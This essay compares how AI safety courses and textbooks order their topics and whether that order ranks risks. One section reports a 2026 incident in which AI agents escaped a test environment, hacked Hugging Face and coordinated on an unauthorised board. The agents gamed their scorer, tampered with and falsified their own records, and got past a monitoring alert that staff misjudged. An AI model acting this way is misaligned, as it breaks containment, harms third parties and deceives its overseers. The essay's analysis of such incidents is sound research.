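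A few weeks into the term, Barak reported in a LessWrong post, *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), that a group exercise had run over time, so he planned to move the material on catastrophic risks and companies' scaling policies to 16 October. The public schedule lists that day only as "Capabilities vs. Safety". Anyone comparing syllabuses by their lecture titles would miss the subject, and anyone who did find it might wrongly suppose that Barak had originally planned to leave it until the seventh lecture.

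Barak also admitted that he knew OpenAI's methods better and found it easier to get speakers from there. OpenAI staff gave the lectures on content policies and economic effects. He raised the conflict of interest himself and invited speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent research groups. Even so, some topics may have been included partly because he knew someone who could teach them. He called the course a "tasting menu" and said many of its topics deserved a course of their own.

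### Four kinds of problem in a course on misuse

CS 152 comes from a different profession, trust and safety, whose teams deal with fraud, harassment and child abuse at internet companies. Alex Stamos, who taught the course with Jeff Hancock, told students that these teams had decades of experience with problems that AI safety researchers were only now discovering.

*AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026) lists four kinds of AI safety problem: an AGI pursuing misaligned goals; accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian; misuse, such as fraud with faked videos; and harm to society from widespread use, such as mass job losses. These are nearly the same as DeepMind's four areas, in a different order.

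Misalignment comes first in this list, but Stamos says the course is mostly about the third kind, misuse. He describes misuse as "happening now" and puts existential problems years to decades away. How much of the course each risk gets is a better guide here to what he wants to teach than the order of the list. Since the course is about trust and safety, its focus on misuse doesn't mean he thinks misuse could do more damage.

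Stamos also sorts ten existing frameworks into his four columns. He marks the 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues as not covering accidents, although one of its four sources of risk, organisational risks, consists of accidents at companies and laboratories. Perhaps he meant that column to cover only faults in the AI system itself. In his entry for Bengio's official report, he separates loss of control from malfunctions, although the 2026 edition treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Someone who relied on his table alone would get a distorted idea of how these works are organised.

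### Papers instead of textbooks

None of the four courses follows an AI safety textbook. Stanford says that CS120 builds mainly on technical research papers. According to the course syllabus, white men in rich countries have written much of the work on existential risk, and the teachers deliberately chose a broader range of scholars. It is easier to include a broad range with a list of papers than with one book. For Princeton's debates, students need claims they can attack and defend, and papers provide these better than a textbook's summaries would.

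Barak had endorsed the Center for AI Safety's textbook but didn't list it on the schedule for his Harvard course, probably because of the kind of course he ran. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, describes a research seminar in which students reproduced published results. Applicants had to repeat an experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly more generally. For the midterm, students recreated one of five papers with a small change.

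The assistant thought that many AI safety papers amounted to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities could do useful work by finding out when the results stop holding. Students need the original papers to do this. In their feedback, students praised the breadth of topics, which helped them map the field, but some wanted more technical depth and more time to challenge the speakers. The assistant doubted that the format would have worked as well for undergraduates.

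Stanford's *Reading Syllabus* for CS 152 in spring 2026 assigns chapters of an open textbook that Stamos and his colleagues wrote for the course. The book is not about AI safety, and the syllabus lists the readings for both AI safety lectures as still to come.

Shorter programmes also tend to begin with alignment. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course, began with the alignment problem, moved on to methods and evaluation, then interpretability and monitoring, and ended with social questions. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, starts with machine learning and the direction of AI progress, then covers badly specified rewards, then "inner alignment", which deals with the goals a model learns. That opening closely resembles the early 2023 version of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

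### Two newer open handbooks

*Trust and Safety*, the CS 152 book by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, is a handbook on a neighbouring subject that also covers AI. Its outline has 12 chapters, most of them on a kind of abuse or a technical tool. Fraud comes second, machine learning fifth and "Abusing AI" ninth, between terrorism and misinformation. The ninth chapter was still unwritten in a copy from December 2025. AI appears in the outline as one more means of abuse, and no chapter title refers to misalignment. The lecturers did not follow the book's order and moved AI safety up to the third class.

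Lakew (2026), in *AI Safety & Security*, deals with AI agents and treats safety and security as one subject. An agent's tools give attackers a way in, and its independence creates the safety problem. The handbook has three planned parts, on foundations, topics and the frontier of research, but only the first was available in late May 2026. In the chapter *The AI Safety & Security Landscape*, Lakew lists five core areas:

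1. Alignment
2. Robustness and security
3. Interpretability and explainability
4. Systemic safety
5. Monitoring and control

Four of these resemble the areas in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and interpretability is the addition. In 2021 "systemic safety" meant protecting an AI system's surroundings, but Lakew uses it for the broader effects of deployment, including cybersecurity, social and economic effects, and catastrophic risks. The heading now covers the original defences and much of what other writers call systemic risk.

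After the overview, Lakew's topic chapters also follow each line of research in chronological order. The timeline starts with theory from before 2015, including early work on values and rewards, followed by work on attackers from 2014 to 2019 and the "alignment era" from 2019 to 2022. Lakew notes that the periods overlap.

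## The outlines side by side, and whether their order ranks the risks

The problem lists of 2016 and 2021, the Center for AI Safety's textbook and the AI Safety Atlas cover many of the same subjects, but at different levels of their outlines. In this table, a section is any titled division smaller than a chapter, and a passing mention is a line or a few paragraphs under another heading.

| Subject | 2016 list | 2021 list | Center for AI Safety textbook | AI Safety Atlas |
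|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by AI systems | Passing mention | Section, on honesty | Sections in Chapters 1 and 3 | Sections in Chapters 2 and 5 |
| Misuse | Passing mention | Section, shared with other hazards | Section | Section |
| Competition between developers | Absent | Passing mention | Chapter 7 and a section | Section |
| Fairness | Passing mention | Passing mention | Section | Absent from chapter titles and risk classes |
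| Interpretability | Passing mention | Passing mention | Section, within monitoring | Chapter 9 |
| Governance | Passing mention | Passing mention | Chapter 8 | Chapter 4 |

Coverage of governance grew the most, from a sentence or two in each list to a chapter in each book. Coverage of deception also grew. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues mentioned a robot that hides when people are around so that they can't point out new messes. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has a section on making models honest and a separate passage on covert behaviour, which gives the example of simple digital organisms that evolved to play dead whenever they were being monitored. Both books discuss deception in several places, but neither has a chapter on it.

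### Fairness and the two research communities

Fairness has the lowest place overall, possibly because people who write about AI safety seldom work with people who study fairness. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart the two groups are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. In a trial, the terms had wrongly matched 41 per cent of unrelated papers to safety and 56 per cent to ethics, so they used a language model to remove off-topic papers, which left 6,442. About 45 per cent of these contained only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and fewer than 10 per cent both.

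Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, more than would be expected by chance.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker evidence of a divide. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 53 per cent when the categories were shuffled at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, rather than from a fragile link between the fields. Within five steps, 17 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 24 per cent of safety pairs and 15 per cent of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were about as far from one another as from safety researchers. About half the authors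 in the map had used terms from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller took some of their safety terms from the Center for AI Safety's textbook, but they counted "machine ethics" and "AI governance" as ethics terms. By that standard, Chapters 6 and 8 of the textbook, which take up 128 of its 488 pages, are about ethics. Hendrycks therefore covers much more of what the ethics community studies than his 11 pages on fairness suggest. Most of those 128 pages, though, concern what AI should aim for and how to regulate it rather than discrimination by systems already in use.

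Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the communities apart. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and attention from people AI already harms to unlikely disasters. Critics of ethics research say its calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. The second argument might explain why a list of research problems would leave fairness out, but it isn't a very good reason, because researchers have numerical measures of fairness, and "fairness metrics" is one of the study's search terms.

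A single outline can include both safety and unequal access to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report mainly by Google researchers, covers first the assistant itself, then its relationship with its user, and then its effects on society. Safety has 13 pages in the third part, and unequal access has 11 in the fifth. Access comes later because the report's scope gradually widens, so its position doesn't suggest that Gabriel and colleagues think it matters less.

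### Which risk each signal makes primary

Each of the five signals can point to a different primary risk. For omission, the table lists the kind of risk that remains after the authors leave out other subjects.

| Signal | 2016 list | 2021 list | Textbook | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Side effects | Rare, extreme events | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Share of space | Reward hacking and distributional shift | Undetected hazards and misaligned goals | AI race | Misalignment |
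| Rank | Five problems tie | Four areas tie | Four sources tie | Misalignment |
| Explanatory role | Too little oversight | Competition, late safety work and complexity | AI race | Growing capabilities and competition |
| Omission | Accidents | Technical hazards | Catastrophes | Misalignment |

In the 2016 paper, reward hacking and distributional shift have about four pages each, side effects and scalable oversight have three each, and safe exploration has two. The individual problems are not in order of length, but if they are grouped by cause, the two that come from a wrong objective (side effects and reward hacking) come first and take up the most space, with seven of the 16 pages.

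Scalable oversight comes third in the list, but Amodei and colleagues used it more than any other item to explain the other problems. They argued that relying on less thorough checks makes both side effects and reward hacking worse. A thorough inspection would have caught the broken vase and the dirt under the rug.

The 2021 list puts robustness first but gives it two pages, compared with three each for monitoring and alignment. Besides the competition described in the introduction, the alignment section warns that companies will choose the goals of powerful systems and may not act in the public interest.

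Three of the four outlines therefore rely heavily on competition to explain the risks, but it is never the first risk listed. This may be because it is hard to explain why a race makes companies careless before readers know what careless companies might release.

The three signals that point to misalignment in the Atlas are weaker evidence together than they seem, because they all reflect one decision. Grey and colleagues chose to write four technical chapters mainly about misalignment and none about misuse, so misalignment was bound to have more pages, a higher rank and no conspicuous gap.

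### The Hugging Face incident under each outline

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals.

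Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

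| Outline | Where the incident fits best | Cause that readers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 list | Reward hacking | Agents could seek a passing score without doing the task |
| 2021 list | Monitoring, and proxy gaming under alignment | Staff saw warnings but didn't grasp what they meant |
| Textbook | Rogue AIs (Chapter 3) and organizational risks (Chapter 4) | Agents pursued the wrong goal, and the company's precautions failed |
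| Atlas | Misalignment (Chapters 5, 6 and 7) | Training and testing let unintended behaviour develop |

The 2016 heading still fits well. OpenAI compares the agents to the boat-racing one in the 2021 list. It found that 198 of the 898 test tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Amodei and colleagues had suggested using an isolated environment to keep a system away from its own reward, while warning that careful engineering wouldn't catch every bug. But they had no heading for hundreds of agents helping one another to cheat.

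Readers of the 2021 list would probably look at the warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The alarm worked, but staff misjudged the danger. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had asked for research on this step of deciding whether an anomaly is a nuisance or a hazard.

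The incident also involved deception. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7 per cent of the records they checked contained small falsifications that worked. In every case the investigators saw, the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not a person.

Of the textbook's four sources of risk, rogue AIs is the closest match. But the corresponding chapter is called "Single-Agent Safety", an odd place for a group effort in which some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. Chapter 7 covers cooperation in more detail. There is also a good case for organizational risks, because an internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people who led the response to a related breach in early July didn't understand the board's importance, and testing soon resumed.

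Neither investigation provides evidence that competition caused the attack, although the textbook gives the AI race the most space and uses it to explain the most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted their models had hacked real systems during testing. That could mean all three companies were in too much of a hurry, or that they shared a technical problem.

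The Atlas classifies risks by who is responsible, so this one is misalignment. Its chapter on specification would cover the attempts to cheat and tamper. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, which falls under the chapter on generalization. The chapter on evaluations is relevant too, because OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to measure the agents' full capabilities, but the test also revealed their propensities.

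No person directed the attack, so none of the four outlines would put it under misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses cyberattacks under malicious use, and this one would have looked much the same to Hugging Face if criminals had directed it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents knew they were doing something out of bounds, which makes the attack misalignment rather than a mistake under Google DeepMind's four areas.

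The outline of OpenAI's technical report also gives conflicting signals about which risk matters most. Security comes before alignment in both the lessons and the plan of action. But the lessons spend two pages on security and six on alignment, while the plan spends three on security and one on alignment. Judging by page count, a reader would conclude from the lessons that misalignment was the main problem and from the plan that security was. The report may also understate the organizational causes, because OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents.

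### What order reveals about an author's beliefs

There are good reasons to think the order of topics reveals something about how these authors rank the risks. No exam board or ministry tells them where to begin, and they know that many readers stop early. An author who thought one risk was far worse than the others would have reason to cover it near the start.

How much we learn from a book's opening topic depends on how often authors who rank the risks differently would open with it too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an author considers misuse the gravest risk. Suppose also that authors who believe this open with misuse 90 per cent of the time, and that other authors do so 70 per cent of the time because it is easy to teach. If the book opens with misuse, the chance rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent.

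An outline that opened with deceptive AI would be stronger evidence of what its authors fear most. Suppose the reader again starts with a 50 per cent chance, this time that the authors fear deception most. Suppose also that 30 per cent of authors with that fear would open with deception, compared with 3 per cent of others. The chance then rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.03), or 91 per cent. These figures are invented. None of the four outlines opens with a topic as surprising as deception.

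The two books order much of their material by what readers need to learn first. On the Atlas's website, Grey and colleagues promise learning paths "from fundamentals to advanced topics", which are ordered by difficulty. Hendrycks's textbook is modular, so readers may not follow the printed order at all.

Authors also inherit plans from earlier work. The Atlas began as a university course, as *Announcing CeSIA* confirms, and markov's *AI Safety 101* series describes an early version with ten two-hour sessions. The first plan for the book had ten chapters. The match may be a coincidence, but part of the outline could easily have come from a university timetable.

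The authors' disclaimers are also evidence against treating the order of topics as a ranking. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on the topics they left out, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls its section on systemic safety "nonexhaustive". These statements are only moderate evidence, because authors can easily be polite about other people's subjects.

Hendrycks's detailed chapters reverse the order of his overview. The library abstract of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* has a third order, with accidents before competition. The order of topics is therefore a poor guide to any ranking he may have in mind.

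### Evidence on readers

Even if authors don't mean to rank the risks, readers might take the order as a ranking. There is very little evidence on whether they do. The student surveys for the Atlas and its drafts measured how much students liked the text, and the published results don't show whether anyone changed their mind about which risk was worst. Grey's observations of people leaving courses early suggest that many students never reach the later topics, but don't show what those students went on to believe.

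Project topics are only slightly more informative. The Center for AI Safety featured eight projects by students who took its course in spring and summer 2025. Three were about governance or strategy, two about attacks on AI systems, two about ways of testing models, and one about whether AI systems reason. None was about bioterrorism or disinformation, as one might have expected if the book's opening section had strongly influenced the students. But the centre chose which projects to feature, the students had their own interests and jobs, and nobody knows what they would have worked on after reading the chapters in another order.

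Some courses have accidentally come close to testing whether the order of topics affects students' views. The Center for AI Safety swapped the first two chapters for its online course, and AGI Safety Fundamentals changed its order between 2022 and 2023. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the students' views afterwards. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because the later students had also seen more news about AI.

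A proper test would randomly assign students to two versions of a course with the same readings in different orders, and ask them to rank the risks before and after. Suppose that 50 per cent of those who start with misuse end up ranking misuse as the most serious risk, compared with 40 per cent of those who start with misalignment. The organisers would need about 385 students in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, or 770 in total, which is roughly as many as the Atlas was attracting in a year. They would also have to question students who dropped out, because the order of topics determines which risks those students read about before leaving.
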